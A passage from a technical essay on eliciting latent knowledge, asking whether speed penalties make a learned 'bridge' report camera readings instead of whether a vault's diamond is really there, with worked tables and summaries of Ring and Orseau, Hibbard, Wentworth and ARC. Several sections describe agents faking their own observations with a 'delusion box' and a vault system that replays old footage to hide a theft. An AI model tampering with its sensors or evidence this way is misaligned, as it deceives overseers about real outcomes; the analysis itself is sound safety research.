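where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x and Kᵗ(x) is the version with a hard cap of t steps. The difference is the number of extra bits that a deadline costs. Giving both programs the state z as input makes the measure conditional. Logical depth starts from a number of extra bits and asks for the time, while computational depth starts from the time and asks for the extra bits. The 2008 paper by Antunes, Matos and colleagues shows that the two match closely.

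No general method can compute either quantity, because both depend on the length of the shortest program. Calling a concept deep means claiming that no short program computes it quickly, and for everyday concepts this claim is nearly always a conjecture.

### Counting, simulating, reconstructing, decrypting

A one-carat diamond has about 10²² carbon atoms. A short program can count them by visiting each atom once and checking its neighbours. At a billion atoms per second, this takes about 300,000 years, but nearly all of that time goes into reading the input, so the computation isn't deep in any useful sense. Many processors could share the work and then add their totals in pairs, which takes only about 73 rounds of addition. It therefore makes sense to call the running time of a concept's program long only if it is much longer than the time needed to read the state.

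A time penalty doesn't distinguish between steps spent reading atoms and steps spent on a long chain of deductions. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so 10²² steps of either kind add about 73 bits. A longer program can't avoid the work of counting atoms, because any atom could change the total and an exact program has to look at all of them. A bridge can save time here only by giving up exactness, for instance by counting a small sample and scaling up.

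The outcome of a long simulation can be deep. Suppose the owner wants to know whether a crack in the pedestal will make the diamond fall within a year. A short program can hold the laws of motion and the number of steps, but if each step covers a femtosecond, a year takes about 3 × 10²² steps, and each step updates every atom. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) connects depth with processes whose outcome can't be computed much faster than by going through all the steps. Some long processes do have shortcuts. A planet in a simple orbit takes centuries to reach a given position, but a formula gives the position almost at once. An engineering formula for cracks might do the same for the pedestal, which would make the outcome shallow.

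The owner might also care whether the diamond is the original or an atom-for-atom copy. The atoms on the pedestal would be arranged the same way in either case, so a bridge has to reconstruct the object's history. If the model tracks every particle, including the light that has left the building, and its laws are reversible, a short program can run them backwards, in about as many steps as it takes to run them forward over the same period. If the model leaves out particles that carried the traces away, the two histories may lead to the same z, and then no bridge can tell them apart, however long its program is or however long it runs.

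Even with complete information, working out the past gets harder over time. Bennett's 2018 talk illustrates this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a simple reversible rule. At first, the depth of a snapshot increases with the length of its real history. But after the system reaches equilibrium and runs for an immense random time, a typical snapshot is shallow. To reproduce an n-bit snapshot from its real beginning, a program must specify the exact number of steps, which takes about n bits. Such a program is no shorter than one that prints the snapshot directly, so the real history is no more plausible than the snapshot having no history.

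Decryption gives the clearest trade between running time and program length. Suppose the state contains a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, and the decrypted text is recognisable. A short program can try all 2¹²⁸ keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. A program that contains the key is 128 bits longer and finishes almost at once. If no better attack on the cipher exists, the plain text is very deep at any tolerance below 128 bits and shallow above it. A simulated mind that runs in encrypted form would raise the same problem. A one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once, does not allow this trade. Every message of the right length fits the encrypted text equally well, so a longer computation cannot recover the original without the key.

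### Time, length or a substitute

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the valued concept, and suppose the concept's depth at tolerance s is greater than T steps. By the definition of depth, every program that computes the concept within T steps is longer than K + s bits. A selection rule that excludes bridges taking more than T steps must therefore select either a bridge longer than K + s bits or one that computes something else.

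A small example shows how the type of time penalty matters. Suppose the owner wants to know whether an encrypted message orders a guard to remove the diamond, and all such messages use the same key. Trying one key takes 1,000 steps. A third bridge uses the sender, the time of sending and which vans left the depot afterwards, instead of the text. It gives the right answer in every labelled episode, so all three bridges fit the data equally well. Each score below is the bridge's length plus its time penalty.

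| Bridge | Length | Steps | Length only | Levin's charge | One bit per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every key | 500 bits | 3.4 × 10⁴¹ | 500 | 638 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Contains the key | 628 bits | 1,000 | 628 | 638 | 629 |
| Judges by sender and vans | 550 bits | 1,000 | 550 | 560 | 551 |

With no charge for time, the rule selects the bridge that tries every key, which reads the message correctly even if the guards change their habits. Under either time charge, it selects the substitute. Levin's charge scores the two exact bridges equally, because trying all the keys adds as many bits for time (128) as storing the right key adds for length. The linear charge penalizes the exhaustive search too heavily for it to be selected, but leaves the stored key only 78 bits behind the substitute. A few labelled episodes in which the guards behaved unusually could make up that difference.

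Storing keys also becomes less attractive when there are many of them, since an exact and fast bridge for 1,000 unrelated keys would need 128,000 extra bits. And unless someone gives them the key, the engineers, or whatever training process finds the bridge, still have to do the same search to get it.

Logical depth guarantees that any fast, exact bridge is long. It doesn't determine the choice by itself, because a shallow proxy wins only if one exists that agrees with the labels.

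### Depth as a goal

One writer wanted an AI system to seek out deep computation instead of avoiding it. *Proposal*, a forum post from 2014, asks what an all-powerful optimiser should maximise if the aim is to keep human history going. Its answer is a ratio,

f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u),

where u is the future state of the universe, h is a record of humanity up to now, and D(u/h) is the depth of u for a machine that already has h. The record could include human DNA, psychology and institutions. The hope was to favour computations that build on humanity and to penalise ones that don't need it.

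One critic soon described terrible futures that seemed to satisfy the formula. A machine might overwrite people's brains with a program that solves logic puzzles, or use living people as the parts of a giant computer. The proposer replied that such computations would be deep with or without h, so the denominator would count against them. The critic then argued that a machine could use a one-time pad to hide deep results in human bodies or artefacts, where they would look like noise to anyone without the blueprint. The result would be shallow in absolute terms but deep relative to humanity. The proposer answered that a random pad is shallow while human history is deep, but admitted that something was seriously wrong with the formulas.

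A simpler flaw is that the formula favours futures to which humanity contributed nothing. By the proposer's reasoning, having h can only reduce the computation needed to reach u, so D(u/h) is at most D(u), and the ratio is highest when h doesn't help at all. Later in the discussion, the proposer considered maximising D(u) − D(u/h) instead, which is the amount of computation that having h saves.

That fixes the direction, but the goal is still wrong. Since u can be computed by first computing h and continuing from there, D(u) is at most about D(h) + D(u/h), so the saving is at most about D(h). A hard disk with a copy of h in an otherwise lifeless universe already reaches this maximum, because h takes a long time to compute from scratch but is trivial to copy. One commenter asked why the machine wouldn't do this by storing everyone's brain scans and killing the people. Another pointed out that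 it could repeatedly apply a hash function, which scrambles data into a fixed-length string, to h. The result would depend on h without preserving anything that people value in it, and by the same calculation it would score about as high as a flourishing civilisation.

The critic also argued that the shortest computation from h to u would almost certainly bypass both physics and human brains, because both take an enormous amount of computation to produce their results. The proposer suggested putting whatever matters about brains into h, and measuring depth on a universal computer that simulates physics, so that no computation could be faster than physics. The first suggestion still requires someone to specify what matters about brains, which was the original problem. The second doesn't work for every process, because a simulated world can contain computers that take shortcuts, just as real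 computers predict eclipses centuries ahead in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows whether similar shortcuts exist for human lives, but an optimiser with this goal would have a reason to look for them.

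## Why a time penalty can select the cheaper proxy

Even when the valued concept is slow to compute, a time penalty selects a proxy only if the proxy fits the data and the time it saves outweighs any difference in length. These conditions are easier to distinguish in a model that explicitly defines the world states, sensor readings and goal.

### States, readings and a vacuum cleaner

The forum post *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, on how an AI system could learn values from human behaviour, contains a model of this kind. It represents an ontology as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts without seeing its whole environment. The ontology consists of a set of world states, the probability of starting in each, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and an observation function that gives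 the probability of each sensor reading in a given state.

The example in the post is a vacuum cleaner on a row of ten squares. Each square starts clean with a probability of one half. The machine can move left, move right or suck, and sucking cleans a dirty square nine times out of ten. The goal is to maximize the number of clean squares summed over all moments, with each moment weighted 1 percent less than the one before. The valued concept therefore depends on all ten squares, although the machine senses only the square it is on.

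Because the person and the AI may have different ontologies, the post adds a map φ that turns each history in the AI's ontology into a probability distribution over histories in the person's. The AI values a history ω at E[U_H(φ(ω))], the average of the person's utility function U_H over the translations of ω. De Blanc used the same construction for single states, and the post refers to his method for choosing φ. It doesn't discuss penalising φ for its running time.

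The author argues that φ would have to be extremely reliable. The AI searches for histories with a high value, so if φ translates even one terrible history into one that looks good, the AI may choose a plan that leads there. If φ erred on one history in a billion, it would be excellent for describing histories picked at random, but the AI's search could lead straight to the one where it errs.

A time penalty hardly matters in the vacuum cleaner's world. Checking ten squares takes perhaps ten times as long as checking one, which adds 3.3 bits under Levin's penalty. The objection to time penalties is about ontologies in which the valued concept takes far more computation than that.

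### The argument in four premises

The objection runs as follows:

1. Any bridge that computes the valued concept exactly takes many steps, unless its program is very long.
2. A proxy agrees with the valued concept on every case in the selection data.
3. A fairly short program computes the proxy in few steps.
4. The charge for time costs the slow object bridges more than they save in length.

The proxy then scores better than any object bridge, whether slow or very long. The rule will therefore select this proxy or another bridge that scores even better, but not an object bridge.

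The comparison between a proxy and a slow object bridge comes down to one inequality. Write L for a bridge's length in bits, t for its running time and c(t) for the charge. The proxy wins if

c(t_object) − c(t_proxy) > L_proxy − L_object + M,

where M is the proxy's extra misfit to the labels. Premise 2 sets M to zero, and premise 4 then makes the inequality true. After that only arithmetic remains, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The argument doesn't assume that the AI system is trying to deceive anyone. It also isn't limited to sensor readings, since the bridge that judged encrypted messages by their sender and the movements of vans was a proxy too.

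Premise 1 makes an exception for very long programs. If a slightly longer program could compute the concept exactly and quickly, the engineers could have both speed and accuracy. A concept with great logical depth has no such program, which is why depth matters to the argument. Premise 1 also covers concepts that are slow to compute without being deep, such as a count of atoms.

Premise 1 may be false, because everyday concepts may not take that much computation, or because a bridge may be able to reuse inference the predictor has already done. The rest of this section assumes it is true.

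### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vault's object bridge is a 200-bit program that takes 10¹³ steps per state, and the sensor bridge is a 210-bit program that takes 10⁷. At a billion steps per second, the object bridge takes nearly three hours per answer and the sensor bridge takes a hundredth of a second. Both agree with every label, so their misfits are equal and the table omits them.

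| Rule | Object bridge | Sensor bridge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 200 | 210 | object bridge wins by 10 bits |
| Schmidhuber: twice the length + log₂ of time | 443.19 | 443.25 | object bridge wins by 0.07 bits |
| Levin: length + log₂ of time | 243.2 | 233.3 | sensor bridge wins by 9.9 bits |
| Length + one bit per 10⁹ steps | 10,200 | 210.01 | sensor bridge wins by about 9,990 bits |
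| Hard cap at 10¹⁰ steps | excluded | 210 | sensor bridge wins |

The sensor bridge is a million times faster than the object bridge, which gives it an advantage of log₂ 10⁶, or 19.9 bits, under a logarithmic time penalty. Under Levin's rule, this outweighs the object bridge's 10-bit advantage in length. Schmidhuber's rule doubles the length advantage to 20 bits, so the two bridges nearly tie.

Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary program text, so writing both bridges in another programming language could easily reverse any of the first three results. The last two are much more robust. Under the linear time penalty, the object bridge would have to be thousands of bits shorter than the sensor bridge to be selected, which is impossible because the sensor bridge is only 210 bits long. Under the cap, the object bridge could not be selected however short it was.

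A cap may also be hard to avoid in practice. The vault's system compares many candidate plans before it acts. Checking a thousand of them one after another would take about 116 days with the object bridge and ten seconds with the sensor bridge. Even engineers unfamiliar with speed priors would reject a bridge that was too slow to help prevent a burglary.

### When the sensor misleads

Premise 2 is false if the labelled data include some correctly labelled episodes in which the camera shows a diamond although the thief has taken it. If both bridges assign 99 percent probability to their predictions, the sensor bridge's log loss on each such episode is log₂ 99, or about 6.63 bits, higher than the object bridge's.

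Under Levin's rule, the sensor bridge's lead of 9.9 bits is worth 1.5 of these episodes, so two are enough to reverse the result. The lead of 9,990 bits under the linear charge takes 1,507. Under the cap no number is enough, because the object bridge isn't among the candidates. The figures depend on how confident the answers are:

| Confidence | Extra misfit per misleading episode | Needed under Levin's rule | Needed under the linear charge | Needed under the cap |
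|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 bits | 4 | 3,152 | no number is enough |
| 99% | 6.6 bits | 2 | 1,507 | no number is enough |
| 99.9% | 10.0 bits | 1 | 1,003 | no number is enough |

Higher confidence helps the object bridge, since a confident wrong answer is penalized more. Declaring the answers 99.9 percent reliable to exploit this would be risky, because a few careless labels would then have the same exaggerated effect.

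Misleading episodes may also be rare. If the camera misleads once in a thousand ordinary episodes, the engineers need about 2,000 labelled episodes to reverse the result under Levin's rule and about 1.5 million under the linear penalty. They can reduce these numbers by staging thefts.

Even a steep penalty such as the cap need not select a proxy if the data are good enough and a fast program computes the valued concept exactly. Suppose a third bridge does this in 10⁷ steps with a 5,000-bit program. It is as fast as the sensor bridge and 4,790 bits longer, so it wins after 723 misleading episodes under either the cap or the linear charge. Under the linear charge, this is well before the slow object bridge would win. Levin's rule would never select the third bridge over the slow object bridge, which is 4,800 bits shorter and whose slowness adds a penalty of only 19.9 bits. But someone has to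 find the fast program, and for a deep concept it may be far longer than 5,000 bits.

### If length alone already favours the proxy

One objection to the argument is that a preference for short programs would select the same proxy even without a time penalty. This happens with the very large predictor described by Christiano and colleagues, where the object bridge becomes longer than a human simulator. In *ELK prize results*, which reports the outcome of a contest for solutions to the vault problem, the Alignment Research Center tests proposals against cases where the human simulator is both much simpler and much faster than the object bridge.

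ARC also describes a less obvious proxy for these cases. A bridge can use the predictor's internal state as a string of random numbers to pick one possible world that fits the footage, then answer every question about that world. Its answers are consistent with one another and depend on the internal state, as an object bridge's would, but they contain no more information about the diamond than the footage does. Where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the object bridge, this bridge is too. Checking that a bridge uses the internal state would therefore not rule out proxies.

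If the sensor bridge in the example were 190 bits long instead of 210, it would win by 10 bits on length alone, and the object bridge would lose even without a time charge. Levin's charge would still increase the sensor bridge's lead from 10 bits to 29.9, and the number of misleading episodes needed to overcome it from two to five. With the linear charge, that number would be 1,510.

Whether a time charge can change the choice at all depends on how the bridges compare in both length and speed:

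| | Object bridge is slower | Object bridge is faster |
|---|---|---|
| **Object bridge is shorter** | a time charge can switch the choice to the proxy | the object bridge wins with or without the charge |
| **Object bridge is longer** | the proxy wins with or without the charge | a time charge can switch the choice to the object bridge |

These entries assume that both bridges fit the data equally well. The four-premise argument shows that the time penalty is responsible for selecting the proxy only in the top left cell. Christiano and colleagues were hoping for the bottom right cell when they turned to penalising computation. It is hard to say which cell realistic bridges would fall into, because nobody knows the shortest program for either.

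The reply is correct about the bottom left cell, so removing the time penalty won't always prevent a proxy from winning. But it's an odd defence of time penalties, because the proxy wins in that cell anyway and the penalty increases its lead. It also doesn't address the cases where the object bridge is shorter.

### If the charge is only logarithmic

The argument works even with a mild time penalty such as Levin's, which counts a millionfold difference in speed as much as about three wrong answers given with 99 percent confidence. Even if the object bridge took 10³⁷ steps instead of 10¹³, its penalty would be only 99.7 bits higher than the sensor bridge's. After subtracting 10 bits for the difference in length, 14 misleading episodes would be enough to select the object bridge, though it might be impossible to run in practice.

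This is a good reply wherever the data include a reasonable number of misleading episodes with correct labels. If they include none, the rule still chooses the sensor bridge even when the penalty is mild, because any lead is enough. Most people would also consider a lead of 9.9 bits large, since it gives the sensor bridge about 977 times the object bridge's weight.

A time penalty this mild also can't be relied on to select an object bridge over a much shorter human simulator. If the object bridge is 1,000 bits longer and both fit the data, Levin's rule favours it only if the human simulator is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times slower. If someone thinks the penalty is too small to favour a proxy by much, they can't consistently rely on the same penalty to overcome such a large difference in length.

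A linear penalty can also be mild. In the example, any rate below about one bit per trillion steps leaves the object bridge ahead. But to choose such a rate, the engineers would have to know roughly how long the object bridge takes to run and how many bits shorter it is than its rivals, and they are running the selection because they don't have the object bridge yet. If they guess a rate a thousand times too high, they get the 9,990-bit gap in the table.

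Engineers often face hard caps on running time rather than logarithmic penalties. An ordinary neural network has a fixed running time, which acts as a cap whether or not anyone has added a penalty to the training loss. A deadline for choosing a plan has a similar effect. The reply therefore refutes the claim that *every* time penalty strongly favours proxies, but it is much weaker when the bridge has to fit into a fixed network or finish running before a deadline.

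### If the data improve

Given the break-even numbers, the most practical response seems to be to collect misleading episodes until the sensor bridge is no longer selected. Staging two thefts is easy, and even staging 1,507 might be worthwhile if the diamond is valuable enough. But the content of these episodes matters as much as their number.

Suppose the engineers stage the same trick 2,000 times, always with the same kind of photograph in front of the lens. The original sensor bridge now has about 13,260 bits of extra misfit and loses to the object bridge even under the linear time penalty. But adding a 100-bit routine that detects this kind of photograph and answers "no" makes the sensor bridge fit all the labels. If the routine is fast, the patched bridge scores about 310 bits, against 10,200 for the object bridge, and repeating the trick another million times would not change the result.

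A patched sensor bridge that fits every label beats the object bridge if its patches total less than its original lead. Under Levin's rule this leaves 9.9 bits for patches, too little for almost any useful routine, so the reply works well there. Under the linear charge it leaves 9,990 bits, enough for 99 routines of 100 bits each. Under the cap, the only limit on patches is the length of a fast and exact bridge, if one exists.

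The engineers under the linear penalty therefore need many different tricks. If each trick requires its own 100-bit routine, 100 tricks that each appear 16 times would be enough. Each trick adds either 106 bits of misfit or a 100-bit patch to the sensor bridge's total, and together they add at least 10,000 bits, which is more than its lead. A million copies of one trick wouldn't be enough, because a single patch would handle them all. Real tricks will overlap, though, and a single routine may catch dozens of them without computing anything about the diamond itself.

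The labels also have to be right, because when a well-hidden theft gets a "yes", the 6.6 bits count against the object bridge instead. The result depends on the surplus of correct labels over wrong ones among the misleading episodes. Under Levin's rule, at least 51 labels out of 100 must be correct. Under the linear charge, labellers who get 60 percent of these episodes right would need 7,535 of them to reach a surplus of 1,507. If they get fewer than half right, more data of the same kind strengthens the sensor bridge.

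In the comments on *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, one critic pointed out that the method needs learned preferences to judge situations unlike those in the training data, in particular plans proposed by an AI rather than by people. The critic described this as a general problem of carrying concepts over to a new domain, and was mostly pessimistic about it. In the vault's case, staged thefts can't include tricks that only the planner would find, and the misfit term can't count an episode that isn't in the data.

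Better data can thus defeat premise 2, and not much is needed if the time penalty is logarithmic. Even on this reply, though, the penalty favours the proxy without such data. With a steep penalty, the engineers also have to anticipate more kinds of deception before the object bridge fits the data well enough to outweigh its larger time penalty.

### Keeping more than one bridge

So far, the bridge with the best score has received all the weight. The post discusses two ways for a system to act while it is uncertain which utility function is right, and both could apply to bridges.

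One option is to let the candidates vote on actions in proportion to their probabilities. The author warns that this gives bad results when most of the probability is on wrong preferences. In the example, Levin's rule would give the object bridge about 0.1 percent of the votes, so the sensor bridge would win nearly every vote.

The other is to require plans to do reasonably well according to every candidate, and at least as well as shutting the system down. A plan in which the system itself moves the diamond out of the vault behind a fake picture would then fail under the object bridge, no matter how good the footage looked. The author thinks some version of this could plausibly work, but acknowledges that it has problems. An obvious one is that the engineers need a cut-off, because otherwise every absurd bridge that fits the data could also rule out plans. Suppose they keep all bridges within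 20 bits of the best score. Under Levin's rule, the object bridge is 9.9 bits behind, so it stays. Under the linear penalty, it is thousands of bits outside the limit, and the cap has already removed it.

A commenter proposed a third method, based on Nash bargaining. It uses a group of imagined agents whose utility functions are drawn at random from the candidates, and picks the outcome with the largest product of their gains over some fallback. An agent that gains nothing makes the product zero, so one agent with the object bridge could block a hidden theft. With the weights from Levin's rule, the chance of including at least one such agent is about 64 percent in a group of 1,000 and more than 99 percent in a group of 5,000.

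All of this works only if the system has time to use the object bridge. It could reject most plans with the sensor bridge, then spend about three hours checking each remaining plan with the object bridge, or about 28 hours for ten plans. That would be acceptable for a plan to rebuild the vault over the winter, but too slow during a break-in.

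## Observations and the objects they report

Bridges that work from footage can return quite different things, and they don't all fail in the same cases. Asked about the diamond, a bridge could return

- a *reading*, the picture the camera actually records;
- a *predicted reading*, the picture the camera will record according to the model;
- a *belief*, the conclusion somebody draws from the pictures;
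- the *state of the object*, whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

The table compares the four in some awkward cases.

| Case | Reading | Predicted reading | Owner's belief from the footage | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy | diamond | diamond | it is there | gone |
| Thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | diamond | diamond | probably stolen | gone |
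| Thief whom the model failed to predict | empty pedestal | diamond | stolen | gone |
| The system plays old footage into the camera feed | diamond | diamond | it is there | there or gone |

With the glass copy, the camera works perfectly, so a bridge that only checked for tampering would miss the theft. With the crooked photograph, a careful viewer notices the edges, so the viewer's belief differs from the reading. In the third case the model itself predicts wrongly, and no choice of bridge can correct that. Even an object bridge would give the wrong answer, because it reads the state from the model.

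The last case is the most worrying, because the system that chooses the plans also controls the evidence.

### Agents that control their own inputs

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this situation with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and its surroundings that can replace any observation with another. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action. They consider four agents based on AIXI that differ only in their goals and in how they weight the future.

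The first agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation. A delusion box lets it set the reward to 1 permanently. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes a reward of 1 in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is 67 percent when r̄ is 0.5 and 91 percent when r̄ is 0.9. The agent can bring P as close to 1 as it needs by exploring.

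The second agent has a goal defined on observations, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If three faked observations would satisfy the goal and the real work takes ten actions, the threshold falls to 2⁻⁷, less than 1 percent. The third agent tries to predict its inputs, so it feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

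Ring and Orseau argue for most of this without fully proving it. Their agents needn't be computable, so the problem doesn't come from a shortage of computing time. A time penalty matters here because it could give an agent a goal about readings when its builders wanted a goal about diamonds.

### Goals computed from the model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent can first infer a model of its environment from its history and then compute utility from the model's internal states. If h is the history of actions and observations, q the learned model and z a history of the model's internal states, the utility is

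u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

In one of his two examples, the environment contains a switch that keeps its position for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the next position. It can see the switch, but it can also overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching, it guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

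A small change to the goal reverses this. If the agent scored a point for guessing the next *observation*, overwriting would earn that point on every step, because the agent could always display what it had guessed.

| Goal | Average if it watches | Average if it overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| Match the switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Match the observation | 0.875 | 1 |

The agent in Hibbard's example does act on a belief, since it never has direct access to the switch. But that belief takes account of the agent's own actions, including its decision to overwrite. When the vault's system plays old footage, a belief based only on the footage becomes stronger, while one that also accounts for the system's action does not. So the third item on the list covers both a dangerous goal and a fairly safe one, depending on what the believer knows.

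Hibbard doesn't prove that model-based agents in general avoid deceiving themselves. In a deterministic environment, the agent also loses its reason to keep observing once its model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a page that summarises the approach, illustrates the danger of inaccurate models with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

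The larger gap is how to identify the goal's object in a model learned after the programmers wrote the goal. Hibbard proposes that the agent match a specification to some structure in the learned model. His other example specifies "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because the agent observes two of the environment's three variables. In a different model, the phrase might match several variables or none. For goals about people, Hibbard suggests matching names, descriptions and pictures. He assumes that suitable algorithms exist, and such an algorithm would be a bridge. His examples show why an object bridge is worth having, but not how to select one.

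### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth makes the general claim that people mostly care about latent variables, which are things their minds infer from sense data, such as trees, cars and other people. They care about the true values of these variables rather than their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be happy, even if they never find out whether she is.

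Suppose an AI system learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in its news broadcasts, but they miss the killings in a world where no broadcast mentions them. The system could conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead would require them to predict the consequences, which they often can't do.

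The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Some latent variables may have no counterpart. For example, a person can value the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to them. Trees are more likely to have a counterpart, because the same pattern recurs in many places and examining one tree tells you about others, which gives even a very different mind reason to notice the pattern.

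In Wentworth's setup, a person's utility can depend on variables that the person never computes, because choosing an action only requires knowing how the action changes the utility. A bridge used to compare plans could similarly save running time by ignoring everything the plans don't change.

### Whose steps count

Sensor readings are a natural proxy that is quick to compute, because a predictor has to output them anyway. Once the predictor has finished, a sensor bridge only needs to read the predicted footage, while an object bridge still has to find the diamond among the model's variables.

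Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by fixed rules. Their imagined observers see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain these counts with a list of familiar objects. To find an object in the grid, an object bridge must check every cell of its pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. If observations get coarser as objects get larger, the time needed to infer an observer's conclusion grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the observer's conclusion takes less time to compute than the truth.

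But this comparison counts only the steps a bridge adds. The predictor has already taken many more steps, and it computes the readings last. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty on late variables. A bridge may read any of the predictor's variables, but the penalty counts all the computation needed to reach them. It also counts the bridge's own steps, because otherwise the bridge could read only the predictor's inputs and redo everything else without penalty. In their pseudocode, the bridge receives only the earlier footage, the plan and the random numbers from which the predictor generates a possible history, and has to recompute anything else it uses.

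They expect this to help when a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen rips much later. A bridge that follows the diamond can answer as soon as the model reaches the theft, while one that imitates a viewer has to wait until the end of the footage in case a clue appears.

The invented bridges from the vault example show how much the method of counting steps matters. The object bridge is 200 bits long and takes 10¹³ steps of its own, while the sensor bridge is 210 bits long and takes 10⁷. Suppose the predictor needs 10¹² steps per simulated minute, the plan lasts an hour, and the question is whether the diamond is on the pedestal at minute 20. One version of the sensor bridge uses only the picture from minute 20, and the other uses the pictures from the whole hour. For simplicity, both versions are 210 bits long and take 10⁷ steps of their own. The linear rule again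 adds a penalty of one bit per 10⁹ steps.

| Bridge | Total steps | Levin, own steps | Levin, total steps | Linear, own steps | Linear, total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object bridge | 3 × 10¹³ | 243.2 | 244.8 | 10,200 | 30,200 |
| Sensor bridge, minute 20 | 2 × 10¹³ | 233.3 | 254.2 | 210.01 | 20,210 |
| Sensor bridge, whole hour | 6 × 10¹³ | 233.3 | 255.8 | 210.01 | 60,210 |

Levin's rule selects the object bridge once the time penalty counts total steps. All three running times then include a large shared computation, so they differ by at most a factor of three, and the object bridge's 10-bit advantage in length outweighs that difference.

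Under the linear rule, the object bridge does better than the version that uses the whole hour, but it is still 9,990 bits worse than the version that uses one picture. The bridge and the one-picture version need the same 20 minutes of prediction, so the time penalty for those minutes cancels out. The engineers still need 1,507 misleading episodes to make up the difference.

The new accounting thus counts the predictor's work toward the sensor bridge's computation time. This change alone doesn't make pictures slower to compute than diamonds, since the picture from minute 20 comes only slightly after the state at minute 20.

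### Beliefs that are settled early

Christiano and colleagues also describe a counterexample to their penalty. If each further variable takes a lot of computation, a bridge can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that settles the answer. An honest bridge stops only when it can show whether the diamond is there. Another bridge could output "yes" as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be there or the owner will believe it is, which gives it more chances to stop early.

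Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera so well that no viewer will notice, and then takes the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At the moment of tampering, the theft is still uncertain, but the owner's belief is already settled. The second bridge stops at that moment and outputs that the diamond is safe. The vault's own system might also tamper with the camera, because this could be the only kind of plan for which the bridge outputs "yes".

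The selection rule prefers this bridge only if stopping early saves time in the labelled episodes without producing wrong answers. That could easily happen if, for example, the engineers play old footage from minute 10 onwards during maintenance, while nobody touches the diamond. The bridge could then correctly output "yes" at minute 10.

Whether the saving in steps is large enough depends on the time penalty. Suppose the early-stopping bridge is 400 bits long and spends 2 × 10¹² steps looking for arguments. In a maintenance episode it takes 1.2 × 10¹³ steps in total, compared with 3 × 10¹³ for the object bridge. Under Levin's rule, this lowers its penalty by only 1.3 bits, which can't offset 200 extra bits of program. Under the linear rule, it lowers the penalty by 18,000 bits. If the early-stopping bridge does the object bridge's work in all other episodes, on top of its own search, the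 linear rule favors it once about 11 percent of the episodes are like this one. With a predictor a hundred times slower, about 0.2 percent is enough.

The counterexample is therefore much more serious for a large predictor with a steep time penalty than for a modest predictor with a mild one. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in any plausible case, so one such case is enough for their purposes.

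### Two sensors and a glider

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries to identify an object as the reason several sensor readings are correlated. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. The observers in the example have never seen a glider and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports whether its cell is alive.

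Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of time steps. The observers find this pattern on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often, and guess that something travels from A to B. They train a model that reproduces the readings. Internally, it fills a large grid at random with 10 percent of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the resulting sensor readings.

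The next step is to explain the pattern from inside the model. Treating every cell as independent doesn't explain it, because A and B would then fire independently. A better explanation is that the random grid happens to contain a glider, which has a chance of about 0.004 percent per cell. If the glider is on the right diagonal and nothing gets in its way, the rules imply that it passes A and then reaches B 100 steps later. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004 percent of time steps, which is less than half the observed rate but 40 times the rate expected by chance.

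The explanation can then serve as a detector. For a new pair of readings, the observers check whether a glider appeared in the model and had a clear path. The explanation doesn't apply if A fired because of one glider and B because of another, a distinction that a sensor bridge can't make because the readings are identical.

Other things occasionally produce the same readings, such as a pattern called an acorn or, with physical sensors, a machine built to fool the observers. The Alignment Research Center first hoped that the *simplest* explanation of the training data would leave these out. It now prefers to flag a new case if *any* explanation accounts for nearly all of the training data but not for that case. In the example, an explanation that leaves out acorns still accounts for 99.99 percent of the correlation, so the rule flags an acorn.

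But this rule may flag too much. A glider gun is a pattern that emits gliders. These are real gliders, even though they didn't appear in the starting grid as the explanation requires. The proposed remedy is to look for the *latest* common cause of the two readings, which is the glider as it passes A, not whatever produced it. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure this will work.

The gun also shows a problem with penalizing late variables. If early variables carry a small penalty, the lowest-penalty way to predict that a glider will reach B may be to look for one in the starting grid. The bridge would then refer to the object's origin instead of the object, and it would miss every glider from a gun. The valued concept lies somewhere between the model's inputs and its readings, and a preference for early variables can select one that comes before it.

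### Reading a network's layers

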